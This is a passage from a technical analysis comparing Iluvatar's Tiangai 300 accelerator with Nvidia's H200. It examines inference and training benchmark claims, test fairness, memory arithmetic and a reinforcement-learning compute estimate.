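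The overhead of starting tasks is a bigger problem. If the software starts a separate task for each expert, a card with 32 experts in each of 60 layers starts 1,920 tasks per step. At 2 microseconds each, that adds 3.8 milliseconds, or about 15% of the reading time. Handling all of a layer's experts in one task removes nearly all of this overhead. Software for Nvidia's chips can also group experts this way, so the technique gives Iluvatar an advantage only if its version works better or if the H200 in the test ran without it.

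雷峰网 reports that Iluvatar optimised the chip for small matrices, low-precision arithmetic and coordination with communication, but does not describe the changes. These changes should help most with mixture-of-experts work, as in the GLM-5.3 result, where the Tiangai 300 has 1.15 times the H200's throughput. Low precision probably has the largest effect of the three. In the example above, storing the weights at 4 bits would cut the reading time from 26 milliseconds to 13, far more than a 15% lead requires. 快科技, 雷峰网 and 网易 do not give the number format that either card used for GLM-5.3. If the Tiangai 300 ran at 4 bits and the H200 at 8, the result would reflect the difference in formats as much as the difference in chips.

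### Overlapping communication with computation

Cards that share a mixture-of-experts model exchange data twice in every layer, first to send each token's vector to the cards that hold its experts and then to collect the results. A common way to hide this delay is to split the users into two groups and compute for one while the other's vectors are in transit. If each group needs 100 microseconds of computation and 80 microseconds of exchanges per layer, the two groups take 360 microseconds without overlap and about 200 with it. The drawback is that during decode, a card may have to read the same expert's weights once for each group.

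Faster links also help. 网易's *144芯装进单机柜 天数智芯展示业界最高密度单机柜GPU超节点方案* (2026), an article on Iluvatar's 144-GPU rack, reports 15% more effective bandwidth in one kind of mixture-of-experts exchange. With 15% more bandwidth, moving the same data takes 13% less time. Iluvatar announced a 13% reduction in decode communication delay in July, so the two figures may describe the same improvement.

For short messages, the delay before any data arrives matters more than bandwidth. 网易 reports that Iluvatar aims to cut the delay of one transfer between linked chips from 3–5 microseconds to 1 with its new link engine. A 60-layer model makes 120 exchanges per token, which take 0.48 milliseconds in total at 4 microseconds each and 0.12 milliseconds at 1 microsecond each. If eight cards serving a single user can read the model's active weights in about one millisecond, the whole step would become about a quarter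 shorter. In a full step of 26 milliseconds, the saving would be just over 1%. The 1-microsecond delay is a target, so it may not have contributed to the July and October results.

### Attention-FFN separation

Attention-FFN separation goes further than prefill-decode separation by dividing the decode stage as well. It runs attention on one kind of chip and the feed-forward network (FFN) on another. In the system that Iluvatar showed in October, the second chip comes from a partner that neither 雷峰网 nor 网易 names. Both call it an XPU, a loose term for an accelerator that is not a standard GPU. The system generates an answer as follows:

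1. Tiangai 300 cards do all of prefill.
2. To generate the next token, a Tiangai 300 runs the first layer's attention, using the cache in its own memory.
3. It sends the resulting activations, the vectors that pass from one part of the model to the next, to the partner's chip.
4. The partner's chip runs the experts that the router has chosen and sends the result back.
5. The Tiangai 300 starts the next layer's attention, and the exchange repeats until the last layer.

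The division makes sense because each user adds a cache that attention must read, while all users share the experts' weights. Moving the experts to other chips leaves the GPUs more room for caches and lets several groups of GPUs share one set of experts. Four groups with 128 users each would give every expert about 16 tokens per step, instead of four from a single group.

The drawback is heavy traffic between the chips. Suppose a token's vector has 7,000 numbers of two bytes each. For 128 users, each transfer carries 1.8 MB, which takes 36 microseconds over a 50 GB/s link. With two transfers in each of 60 layers, the traffic adds 4.3 milliseconds to the time each token takes. The operator can keep both kinds of chip busy by alternating between two groups of users, but each user still waits for the transfers.

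Iluvatar says that this system cuts decode delay by 60%, which would make each user's answer arrive 2.5 times as fast. 网易 calls the figure measured, and 雷峰网 attributes the comparison to Iluvatar. Neither gives the baseline, the model, the context length or the number of chips of each kind. The obvious baseline is a group of Tiangai 300 cards that run the experts themselves, but it could be a different GPU. If the partner's chips were added to the same number of GPUs, some of the gain comes from the extra hardware.

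Attention remains on the Tiangai 300, which limits how much time the partner's chip can save. Suppose a decode step took 100 milliseconds before the change, 30 for attention and 70 for the experts. To cut the step to 40 milliseconds, the partner's chip would have to run the experts at least seven times as fast, finishing in 10 milliseconds including all transfers. If attention took more than 40 of the original 100 milliseconds, no partner chip could achieve a 60% cut unless Iluvatar also sped up attention, for example by spreading it over more cards. The claim is therefore most plausible for short contexts, where attention takes little time, or for a baseline that ran the experts slowly.

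Like Iluvatar's partner, Nvidia has a chip that specialises in decode, the LPU, which it recommends for inference where decode dominates and delay matters most. Zou Xuan (邹翾), a vice-president of Iluvatar, told 雷峰网 that such hardware can bring large gains on fixed workloads, but that models and algorithms are still changing quickly. Iluvatar therefore keeps a general-purpose design as its base and adds specialised acceleration. This is a reasonable hedge, though the demonstration suggests that a Tiangai 300 is not always the best chip for the expert layers, which hold most of a large model's weights.

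### Disclosed and undisclosed specifications

Press coverage of Iluvatar's announcements leaves out most of the numbers that an engineer would use to predict how the Tiangai 300 compares with the H200:

| Specification | Public information on the Tiangai 300 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size | 144 GB per card | How many weights and caches fit |
| Number formats | FP4, FP8, FP16, BF16 | Memory use and speed |
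| Memory type and bandwidth | None | Speed of decode |
| Peak arithmetic | None | Speed of prefill |
| Links between chips | "High-speed", no figure for bandwidth | Speed of models that span several cards |
| Power | None | Running cost and cooling |
| Manufacturing process | None | Efficiency and cost of production |
| Chips per card | None | What a comparison per card means |

The benchmarks allow a rough estimate of the Tiangai 300's memory bandwidth. If an H200 achieves 80% of its 4.8 TB/s in practice, a card that decodes 1.05 times as fast needs to deliver about 4 TB/s. The H100's 3.35 TB/s would not be enough even at perfect efficiency. This estimate assumes that both cards ran the same model in the same format and that memory was the bottleneck. It also treats INESA's figure of 1.05 as a measure of decoding speed, although that figure includes prefill.

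The Tiangai 300's peak arithmetic speed is harder to infer, because a more efficient chip can match the H200 with a lower peak. If the H200 runs prefill at 60% of its 8-bit peak, it delivers about 1,190 teraflops. A chip that really reached 90% could match that with a peak of about 1,320 teraflops, a third below the H200's. Even so, Iluvatar would have needed a large step up from the Tiangai 150, whose processing score is about a fifth of the H200's. TrendForce's *China’s Iluvatar CoreX Reportedly to Unveil 2026–28 GPU Roadmap* reports that, according to the Chinese site Mydrivers, such a gain is possible through a better architecture, a better manufacturing process and putting several chips in one package. With two chips per card, each would need only about 2.6 times the Tiangai 150's score for the card to equal the H200.

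The wording of the claim about energy use is uncertain. 钛媒体 reports that the Tiangai 300 matches and surpasses mainstream Hopper products in 能效, which usually means energy efficiency. 网易's article on the rack makes the same claim with the two characters reversed, 效能, which means effectiveness or performance. One outlet may have transposed the characters, and neither gives a figure in watts.

### The memory of the 144-GPU rack

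Iluvatar's rack, the Tiangai 300 IXL144, has 144 GPUs and about 10.1 TB of graphics memory, according to 网易. That is about 70 GB per GPU, roughly half the 144 GB on a Tiangai 300 card.

The most likely explanation is that each card carries two GPU chips with 72 GB each. The rack would then have 144 × 72 = 10,368 GB, which is 10.1 TB if a terabyte counts as 1,024 GB. 雷峰网 gives 144 GB as the memory of a single card, while 网易's headline describes the rack as holding 144 chips (芯). Two chips per card would also fit the multi-chip approach that Mydrivers suggested. This is an inference, because none of these reports gives the number of chips on a card. Iluvatar could instead have built the rack with a version of the chip with half the memory.

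Other coverage obscures the discrepancy with looser language. 中金在线's *维持天数智芯(09903)“买入”评级 发布首个超节点方案天垓300 IXL144* (2026), which carries a research note from the broker Shenwan Hongyuan, calls the rack a 144-card system in one sentence and counts 144 GPUs in the next. If the two-chip explanation is right, the rack contains the equivalent of 72 cards. At INESA's ratio of 1.05 per card, it would match about 76 H200s, while a reader who took each GPU for a card would expect 151. The single-card comparison would also set two Iluvatar chips against one H200. That may not matter to a buyer who pays by the card, but the result would be weaker evidence of how close Iluvatar's chip design has come to Nvidia's.

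## Whether the inference tests show that the chips are equal

A buyer who pays by the card can ignore how many chips each card carries, but needs the per-card performance ratio to be right. The INESA test's ratio of 1.05 is the only inference result from outside Iluvatar, so much of the case that the two accelerators are equal depends on who INESA is and how it arrived at that number.

### INESA and its test

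INESA (上海仪电) is an electronics and information technology group. 快科技 calls INESA's result a third-party measurement, but INESA could have an interest in the outcome as a shareholder, customer or partner. Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the law firm that led the drafting of Iluvatar's listing prospectus, names five investment firms that backed the company. INESA is not among them, but the list covers only leading investors, so a smaller shareholder or a customer would not appear on it. Iluvatar had served more than 380 customers by the end of June 2026, according to Iluvatar CoreX's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), but it is unclear whether INESA is one of them.

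A commercial tie would make the full test report more important, though it would not mean the measurement is wrong. 快科技, 雷峰网 and ServerNews all give the ratio without linking to a report from INESA.

It is also unclear what the 1.05 summarises. Four models in three types of scenario could give up to twelve ratios. 雷峰网 writes that the figure reflects performance under specific model and deployment conditions, which could mean a single combination or an average over several. If the two chips were equal on average, and the twelve ratios scattered around 1.00 with a standard deviation of 3%, the highest ratio would typically be about 1.05, but an average of 1.05 over all twelve would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

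### From a whole cluster to one card

INESA measured a system with prefill-decode separation and converted its output to a single card. Suppose each request needs p seconds of a prefill card's time and d seconds of a decode card's. A system with P prefill cards and D decode cards can then complete

min(P/p, D/d) requests per second

because the slower group sets the pace. Dividing by P + D gives the throughput per card, which therefore depends on how well the operator chose P and D.

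Take a request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. On the assumptions used earlier for a model with 40 billion active parameters, it needs 0.32 seconds of prefill and 0.125 seconds of decode. Sixteen identical cards then perform as follows:

| Prefill cards | Decode cards | Requests per second, prefill group | Requests per second, decode group | Output tokens per second, per card |
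|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 37.5 | 32.0 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 5 | 34.4 | 40.0 | 1,074 |
| 10 | 6 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 977 |
| 8 | 8 | 25.0 | 64.0 | 781 |

Moving one card from prefill to decode, from the first row to the second, raises the output by 7%. That is more than the Tiangai 300's lead, even though all the cards in this example are identical. A competent tester would avoid the split in the last row, and a larger cluster could get closer to the ideal split, which gives 1,124 tokens per second per card. But 快科技 and 雷峰网 do not report how many cards of each kind INESA used or how it divided them between prefill and decode.

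A per-card figure can also combine a strength in one stage with a weakness in the other. With the ideal split for each chip, a hypothetical chip that is 20% faster than the H200 in prefill and 20% slower in decode would be 1.05 times as fast on the requests above. On requests with a 500-token prompt and a 4,000-token answer, where nearly all the work is decode, the ratio would fall to about 0.81. Iluvatar's shorter waits for the first token suggest that the Tiangai 300 also gains more in prefill than in decode. A customer whose models write long answers would therefore want separate ratios for the two stages.

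### How much tuning is worth

A single missing software optimisation can change a result by as much as the gap between the Tiangai 300 and the H200. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a December 2026 article in 钛媒体 by the pseudonymous contributor 半呆君, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek acknowledges that its released code for serving its models lacks one piece of hand-tuned assembly that it uses internally. Without it, one attention routine runs 5% to 10% slower and the whole service up to 5% slower.

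DeepSeek also ran the same model with its experts spread over 8 cards and over 64. 半呆君 reports that the wider arrangement gave higher throughput at every load because each card had fewer expert weights to read. According to DeepSeek, spreading the experts further stops helping once memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck, and extra cards then only add communication. The best arrangement for one chip may therefore be a poor one for another with different memory and links, so giving both chips identical settings is not enough to make a test fair.

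Iluvatar told 雷峰网 that customers can usually move an application to its chips within hours, but that optimising it may take from several days to a week. If Iluvatar's engineers spent that time optimising the test for the Tiangai 300 while the H200 ran a default installation, the result would partly measure their effort. The default installation might still perform quite well, because Nvidia's software is mature and widely used. The reports don't identify the software used on either chip.

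The INESA result makes it credible that the two chips are roughly equal on the tested workload, but it does not establish that the Tiangai 300 is ahead. A chip far behind the H200 would be unlikely to score 1.05 unless the tester had set up the H200 badly.

### The image generation comparison

At the media day, the gap in image generation looked much larger. According to ServerNews, the Tiangai 300 completed every request at 0.101 images per second, and the H200 completed 87.5% at 0.086. Taken at face value, these figures give the Tiangai 300 a 17% lead in speed.

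Most of this lead probably comes from the failed requests. If throughput counts only finished images, and a failed request occupied the H200 for as long as a successful one, then the H200 was attempting

0.086 ÷ 0.875 = 0.098 images per second.

With the failures set aside, the Tiangai 300's lead falls to about 3%. That is within the 2% to 5% that 快科技 reports for multimodal generation in Iluvatar's own laboratory, so the two sets of measurements support each other. If 0.086 already counts failed attempts, the 17% is a real difference in speed, but then it is hard to explain why the laboratory found a much smaller one.

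The success rate probably rests on very few requests, since the simplest way to get 87.5% is seven successes out of eight. If each card received eight requests and one of the sixteen failed at random, there was a 50% chance that the failure would be on the H200.

ServerNews also reports that the Tiangai 300 took 0.64 seconds longer over the task. This is hard to reconcile with its higher throughput. If the cards handled eight requests one at a time, the Tiangai 300 needed 9.9 seconds per image and finished after 79 seconds. The H200 finished seven images in 81 seconds. How fast it was on those seven depends on how long the failed request took:

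| Case | H200's failed request | H200's time per finished image | Tiangai 300's speed compared with the H200's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed request took as long as the others | 10.2 s | 10.2 s | 3% faster |
| The Tiangai 300 took 0.64 s longer per image | 16.6 s | 9.3 s | 6% slower |
| The H200 took 0.64 s longer per image | 7.6 s | 10.5 s | 6% faster |

The middle row fits ServerNews's wording. It would mean that the H200 was faster on every image it finished but had lower throughput because one request hung for about 17 seconds before failing. The last row would apply if the difference was reversed somewhere between the demonstration and ServerNews's second-hand report. Handling several requests at once doesn't explain how a card could have both a longer average time per request and higher throughput, because with the same number of requests in progress on both cards, a longer average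 time always means fewer requests per second.

The reason an H200 would fail one request in eight is therefore more interesting than the 17%. A lack of memory is unlikely, because the two cards differ by only 3 GB and the job would have to need between 141 and 144 GB. A time limit, a crash in the image software or a faulty installation are all more plausible. Cloud companies rent out H200s and could not tolerate such a failure rate, so the fault was more likely in the demonstration's setup than in the chip. If so, the success rates of 100% and 87.5% reflect how the two systems were installed rather than how the chips perform.

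### Throughput at equal user experience

For GLM-5.3 with 64K tokens of context, Iluvatar reports that the Tiangai 300 has 1.15 times the H200's throughput "at equal user experience". Serving more users at once raises a card's total throughput but slows each user's answer, so throughput depends on the speed each user gets. The ratio between two chips' throughput can change with that speed.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a decode step takes a fixed time a, for reading the weights and starting tasks, plus a time b for each of n users. Each user then gets s = 1/(a + bn) tokens per second, and the throughput of the whole card is

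n × s = (1 − a·s) / b.

At low speeds, the time per user, b, determines the throughput. At high speeds, the fixed time, a, matters more because it takes up most of each short step. In an invented example, chip A has a fixed time of 8 milliseconds and needs 0.1 milliseconds per user, while chip B has a fixed time of 5 milliseconds and needs 0.125 milliseconds per user.

| Tokens per second for each user | Chip A, users | Chip A, tokens per second | Chip B, users | Chip B, tokens per second | A divided by B |
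|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420 | 8,400 | 360 | 7,200 | 1.17 |
| 35 | 206 | 7,200 | 189 | 6,600 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 120 | 6,000 | 120 | 6,000 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 45 | 3,600 | 60 | 4,800 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 0.50 |

By comparing the chips at different speeds, the maker of chip A could truthfully advertise a 17% lead at equal user experience and the maker of chip B twice the throughput.

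The ranking of real systems can reverse in the same way. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T*, a page from the open inference benchmark of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares two systems from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the B300 and the GB200 NVL72 (a rack of 72 linked GPUs). Both ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

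| Tokens per second for each user | B300, tokens per second per GPU | GB200 NVL72, tokens per second per GPU | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 4,080 | 9,497 | GB200 NVL72, by 133% |
| 105 | 1,609 | 6,644 | GB200 NVL72, by 313% |
| 154 | 908 | 526 | B300, by 73% |

The H200's throughput also falls steeply as the speed per user rises. In another test by SemiAnalysis, in which the same model family works through recorded coding sessions, each H200 produces 5,534 tokens per second when users get 87 each, 4,175 when they get 120 and 2,497 when they get 153. If the curve is roughly straight between the first two points, lowering the speed from 120 to 115 tokens per second raises throughput by 5%. Few users would notice the lower speed, but the gain in throughput is as large as the Tiangai 300's lead in the INESA test. A ratio of 1.05 is therefore meaningful only if the speeds per user in the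 two runs match very closely.

Nvidia's *AI Inference* says that tuning a system for a single scenario often reduces its efficiency elsewhere on the curve. Nvidia uses this point to promote Blackwell, which it presents as strong across the whole range, but the reasoning also applies to Iluvatar. A tester who knew which speed would count could tune the Tiangai 300 for that speed.

### Equal users or equal speed

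Testers can match two chips by the number of users on each card or by the speed each user gets, and the choice can change the verdict. 半呆君's article compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B200, using charts that DeepSeek published with its serving code. DeepSeek ran both chips in the same configuration, with the experts spread over 64 cards and a context of about 130,000 tokens. 半呆君 read the throughput off the charts, so the figures are approximate. The speeds in the last two columns are throughput divided by users.

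| Users per card | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second per card | B200, tokens per second per card | Ascend as a share of B200 | Ascend, speed per user | B200, speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
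| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

With 8 users per card the Ascend is 7% behind, and with 256 it is 64% behind. 半呆君 concludes that any estimate of how far behind a Chinese card is must state the number of users. With few users, neither chip has enough work to keep its arithmetic units busy, and good software can hide much of the difference in hardware. With many users, the Ascend reaches its limits much earlier.

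At the same speed per user, the Ascend produces only about 32% as many tokens per second as the B200. With 8 users, the Ascend gives each one 338 tokens per second, about 2,700 in total. A B200 can serve about 25 users at that speed, for a total of about 8,400. With 64 users, the Ascend gives each one 131 tokens per second, 8,400 in total, while a B200 produces about 26,500 at that speed. The 7% gap therefore appears only when the tester gives the B200 far fewer users than it can serve.

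DeepSeek reports an average speed of 138 tokens per second in its own service. 半呆君 matches this speed to the Ascend's row for 64 users and infers a ratio of 47%, or about two Ascends for each B200. But an operator who wanted users of both chips to get 138 tokens per second would need to buy about three Ascends for each B200.

Iluvatar was therefore right to set a condition on user experience for its GLM-5.3 result. If the condition means equal speed per user, 1.15 is a fairer figure than one measured with equal numbers of users. But it could mean only that both cards met some minimum, and the tester might then have been able to trade one card's spare speed for more throughput. Measuring even three or four points along the two curves would show whether the 15% holds generally.

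### Conditions for a fair test

Speed per user is only one of the conditions that must be the same for both chips in a comparison. The last column shows what 快科技, 雷峰网 and ServerNews report about the inference tests.

| Condition | Why it matters | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Models differ in size, experts and cache | GLM-5.3 for one result; INESA's four models unnamed |
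| Number format and output quality | Fewer bits give more speed but can make answers worse | None |
| Software on both cards | One routine can be worth 5% | None |
| Users, or speed per user | Moves the result along the curve | "Equal user experience", without a figure |
| Prompt and answer length | Sets the balance between prefill and decode | 64K, or 8K to 128K, of context; no answer lengths |
| Reuse of caches | Can remove most of prefill | None |
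| Number of cards and their division | Changes the throughput per card | None |
| Treatment of failed requests | Turned 3% into 17% in one reading of the image test | None |
| Power | Sets running cost and the number of cards a site can hold | None |

Only the Tiangai 300 has an FP4 mode, so a tester might reasonably let each card use its best number format. The tester would then have to check that both cards produce equally good answers, for example by comparing their scores on the same set of questions, because a card could otherwise win by running a worse version of the model.

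Speculative decoding raises a similar problem, because a card tested with it would easily outperform an equal card tested without it. In this technique, a small, fast predictor proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. DeepSeek assumes three proposed tokens per step and an acceptance rate of 75% in its charts, so a step often produces several tokens where ordinary decoding produces one.

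Cache reuse matters most for agents. If 95% of a 64,000-token prompt is already cached, the H200's minimum prefill time in the earlier example falls from 2.6 seconds to 0.13, plus the time needed to attend to the cached text. On the same chip, raising the cached share to 96% would cut the 0.13 seconds by another fifth, as large a reduction as those Iluvatar reports for agents.

The Tiangai 300's power consumption is undisclosed, and high consumption could reverse a small lead in throughput. If the chip needed 900 watts against the H200's 700, it would produce 18% less output per watt, even with 1.05 times the throughput. A data centre with a fixed power supply would then produce fewer tokens in total.

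雷峰网, which treats the result as good news for Chinese GPUs, similarly writes that customers now need to compare how many requests each system can handle at the same response speed, how it performs over long periods, and how much equipment, electricity and maintenance it requires. A demonstration lasting a few minutes can't show long-term performance.

### Peak figures and the output of the whole chain

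Journalists chose the prompts at the media day, but that settles none of these conditions. Iluvatar's stronger reply is that whole-system output matters more than peak arithmetic. In its interim results, the company describes the new chip as better at turning computing power into tokens, and says that reducing the "full-chain costs" of training and inference has become the core of competition. A comparison of the Ascend and the B200 independently supports this view. The Ascend's peak rate at 8 bits is 804 teraflops, 18% of the B200's 4,500, but it reached between 36% and 38% of the B200's throughput in DeepSeek's prefill tests. A buyer who relied on peak figures would have underestimated the Ascend's relative speed by about half, even in the stage that depends most on arithmetic. 半呆君 attributes this to spare capacity on the B200, which DeepSeek did not push to its limit because it cared more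 about short delays.

However, the output of a complete system is harder to credit to the chip. SemiAnalysis says its tests with fixed prompt and answer lengths give a clearer baseline for the chip than its replays of coding sessions. The replay results also depend on how quickly servers pass caches to each other, how much cache they can hold, and whether the software sends a request to a server that already has the start of the text. INESA's figure is for a complete service, so it is weaker evidence that two chips are equal than a test in which fewer things vary, though it is more useful than a specification sheet to a customer with similar traffic and software.

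### Public benchmarks

Public benchmarks already fix many of these conditions. The most formal is MLPerf Inference, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In its closed division, every company runs the same model and must reach a set share of the reference version's accuracy, which limits how much precision it can give up for speed. The server scenario also limits delay. Companies submit their own results, but other participants can examine them before publication. However, companies choose which systems to enter and can tune them for months.

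SemiAnalysis's benchmark, InferenceX, comes closer to the kind of test needed to check Iluvatar's claim. It reports throughput and cost at stated speeds per user, along with the number format and type of workload. It leaves a gap where it has no measurement for a chip at a given speed. For example, it gives the B200's throughput at 96 tokens per second per user but no figure for the H200 at that speed. The default comparison uses FP4, a number format the H200 lacks, so readers have to check the settings here too.

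AgentPerf, another benchmark from 2026, compares systems by how many agents they can run per megawatt. Its first round used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Nvidia reports that the GB300 NVL72, one of its newer racks, ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 system. This is a best-case figure from Nvidia's marketing, but the benchmark already includes the H200 as a baseline.

快科技, 雷峰网 and ServerNews do not mention an Iluvatar entry in any of the three, although a good result would have been an obvious addition to the INESA test announcement. InferenceX would be the most informative place to start because it already has a curve for the H200. A few results for the Tiangai 300 on the same model, in the same format and at the same speeds would show where it is ahead of the H200 and where it is behind. A result per megawatt would require Iluvatar to disclose the card's power use.

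## Whether the match extends to training

Iluvatar sells the Tiangai line for training, but coverage of the October media day contains only one training result for the Tiangai 300. On an eight-card server using FP8, it trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B at 1.33 times the effective throughput per card of an Nvidia H100. 网易 and 快科技 both report this result, but neither compares the card's training performance with the H200's.

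Shan Tianyi showed this comparison in a screen recording sped up 100 times, according to 网易's *敢和英伟达现场PK的国产GPU，我是服的* (2026). The Tiangai 300 finished while the H100 was still running. At a ratio of 1.33, the H100 would have had a quarter of its work left. Journalists had chosen the prompts for the image and video tests, but they could only watch this one.

### Full training or fine-tuning

网易 and 快科技 call the run a "training demonstration" (训练演示). ServerNews calls it fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

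Iluvatar can't have trained the model from scratch on one server. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two are in the forward pass, which makes a prediction, and four are in the backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight to improve that prediction. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Eight H100s running at half their peak 8-bit rate would need about 28 years for that. The demonstration was therefore either a short stretch of ordinary training or fine-tuning, and fine-tuning is more common on a single server.

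The speed of a run depends more on how many weights it updates than on whether it is called training or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that updates every weight takes as much computation per token as training from scratch. LoRA, a popular shortcut, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them, which saves about a third of the computation and most of the memory. 网易, 快科技 and ServerNews do not specify which method Iluvatar used.

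### The H100's smaller memory

Training needs far more memory than inference, usually 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction and size of the change it needs), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages the optimiser uses to update the weights. Computing in FP8 reduces this only a little, because the software normally still keeps the precise copies. For 32 billion parameters, the total is 512 GB.

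The rest of the memory holds the activations from the forward pass, which the backward pass needs again. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and at 16 bits its activations come to roughly 15 MB per token. If the software spreads everything evenly over the eight cards, the servers compare like this:

| | Eight H100s | Eight H200s | Eight Tiangai 300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 1,128 GB | 1,152 GB |
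| Weights, gradients and optimiser | 512 GB | 512 GB | 512 GB |
| Left for activations | 128 GB | 616 GB | 640 GB |
| Left per card | 16 GB | 77 GB | 80 GB |
| Tokens that fit in one pass | about 8,500 | about 41,000 | about 43,000 |

The H100 server could process fewer tokens at a time, but this is inefficient. When the weights are spread over eight cards, each card has to collect the others' shares during every pass and exchange gradients afterwards. That is about 168 GB of traffic per card, which takes 0.37 seconds over NVLink at 450 GB/s in each direction. At half the peak rate, the arithmetic for 8,500 tokens takes only 0.2 seconds, so the cards would spend much of their time waiting for data. For 43,000 tokens the arithmetic takes about a second, which is long enough for the transfers to finish while the cards compute.

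The other option is to discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass. This frees memory for many more tokens but repeats the forward pass, so each token requires eight operations per weight instead of six, and the run takes 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 times as long.

That is the lead Iluvatar reports. The match may be a coincidence, but two cards with equal arithmetic speed could produce the published result if the H100 had to recompute activations and the Tiangai 300 did not. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100 and nearly as much memory as a Tiangai 300, so it would not have to recompute either, and the lead would disappear. A well-tuned H100 would recompute only the activations that take little compute to regenerate, in which case memory would explain a smaller part of the 1.33.

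This reasoning assumes that Iluvatar updated all the weights, used the 16-byte recipe and kept everything in the cards' own memory. Storing the optimiser's averages at 16 bits would cut the total to 384 GB and double the space left on the H100s. With LoRA, the frozen weights would take only 64 GB, leaving 576 GB on eight H100s, enough for about 38,000 tokens. Memory would then explain little of the lead, and the Tiangai 300 would probably beat an H200 as well.

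If both machines were equally well tuned, each Tiangai 300 card would plausibly deliver about 1.0 to 1.33 times the training performance of an H200. Even the bottom of that range would support Iluvatar's claim to match the H200, at least on one server. The result would be weaker evidence about the chip if each card carries two GPUs, as the memory of Iluvatar's rack suggests. The eight-card server would then contain sixteen GPUs, and a ratio of 1.33 per card would be 0.67 per GPU.

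### From one server to a cluster

Companies train large models on thousands of cards, which brings problems that a single server doesn't have, including slower communication. In a typical H100 cluster, each card has a 50 GB/s network connection to other servers, a ninth of what NVLink provides inside the server. If many servers each train on different text, they have to combine their gradients before every update. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this takes about 0.3 seconds per update, most of which good software can overlap with computation. A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model is harder to train, because the exchanges in every layer may also have to travel between servers.

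Hardware failures also become routine. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per card, an eight-card server would stop about once every nine months. A demonstration on such a server could therefore run without interruption even if its hardware failed several times as often as Nvidia's.

Numerical errors are the hardest of these problems to detect in a short run. The most precise common version of FP8 can round a number by up to about 6%. Training software limits the damage by rescaling numbers and keeping sensitive steps at higher precision, but errors from a small flaw in the chip or its software can still accumulate over weeks and make the model worse. Engineers check for this by comparing the loss curve, which tracks how badly the model predicts its training text, with the curve from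 a trusted chip. 网易 and 快科技 report a speed for the Qwen3-32B run but no loss curve, so the model may have learned less from each token on the faster machine, though there is no sign that it did.

### Step-time variation

The only figure Iluvatar offers on reliability is the variation in step time at full load, which is 0.43% for the Tiangai 300 and 0.76% for a Hopper system. A step is one round of work, such as one weight update in training or one new token per user in decode. 网易 presents the figure as evidence for "token factories", data centres that sell model output, so it may come from inference rather than training.

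Steady step times matter in training because all the servers have to finish before the next update can begin. If the percentages are standard deviations for one eight-card server and the servers vary independently, the slowest of 128 servers in each step would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations behind the average. At a variation of 0.43%, the cluster would lose 1.1% of its time to waiting. At 0.76%, it would lose 2.0%, so the lower variation would save less than 1% of the cluster's time.

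网易 infers that the Tiangai 300 is more stable over long periods. The figure is weak evidence for that, because a server can take almost exactly the same time for every step until it crashes. It also doesn't measure average speed, since a consistently slow card has no variation. Crashes could easily waste more time than uneven steps. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 1,024 cards would stop about 13 times in 26 days. If each stop took up an hour in lost work and restarting, the run would lose 2% of its time.

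### The reinforcement-learning estimate

Iluvatar's other claim about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This combines inference with training, so a chip that is good at both has an advantage. Iluvatar calculates that 1,024 cards could run one round of reinforcement learning, with 50 billion generated tokens, in about 26 days on an existing model with about a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active. 网易 notes that this fits the pace of large developers, which release a new version every month or so.

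网易's other report calls this a "conditional engineering estimate" (条件性工程估算) and 40 billion active parameters its central scenario. Iluvatar has therefore calculated the time, not measured it in a completed run. The implied speed is

50 billion tokens ÷ (1,024 cards × 26 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 22 tokens per second per card.

This is very slow for hardware of this class. Generating a token with such a model takes about 80 billion operations. Training on that token takes another 240 billion, and many methods also run the model over it once more, which adds 80 billion. At 22 tokens per second, the total is about 9 teraflops per card, less than 1% of the H200's peak rate at either 8 or 16 bits.

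Much of the gap could come from work that the count of generated tokens excludes. An agent in training also reads long files and the output of the commands it runs, and processing those tokens takes computation. Cards may also sit idle while test programs run or while the longest attempts finish. Or Iluvatar may have been cautious. The estimate can't show parity with the H200, because a much slower card with enough memory might also generate 22 tokens per second.

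RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a completed reinforcement learning run that took 18 days on 144 Nvidia H200s, with 1,200 tasks and sessions of up to a million tokens. The run started from Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token. Iluvatar's scenario would take about ten times as many card-days for a model with 1.5 times as many active parameters. Comparing the chips' speed would also require the number of tokens RadixArk's model generated. Unlike Iluvatar's estimate, RadixArk's run produced a model that others can download and test. Training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a difficult test of agents, from 5.6% to 12.0%.

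### Large models trained on Chinese chips

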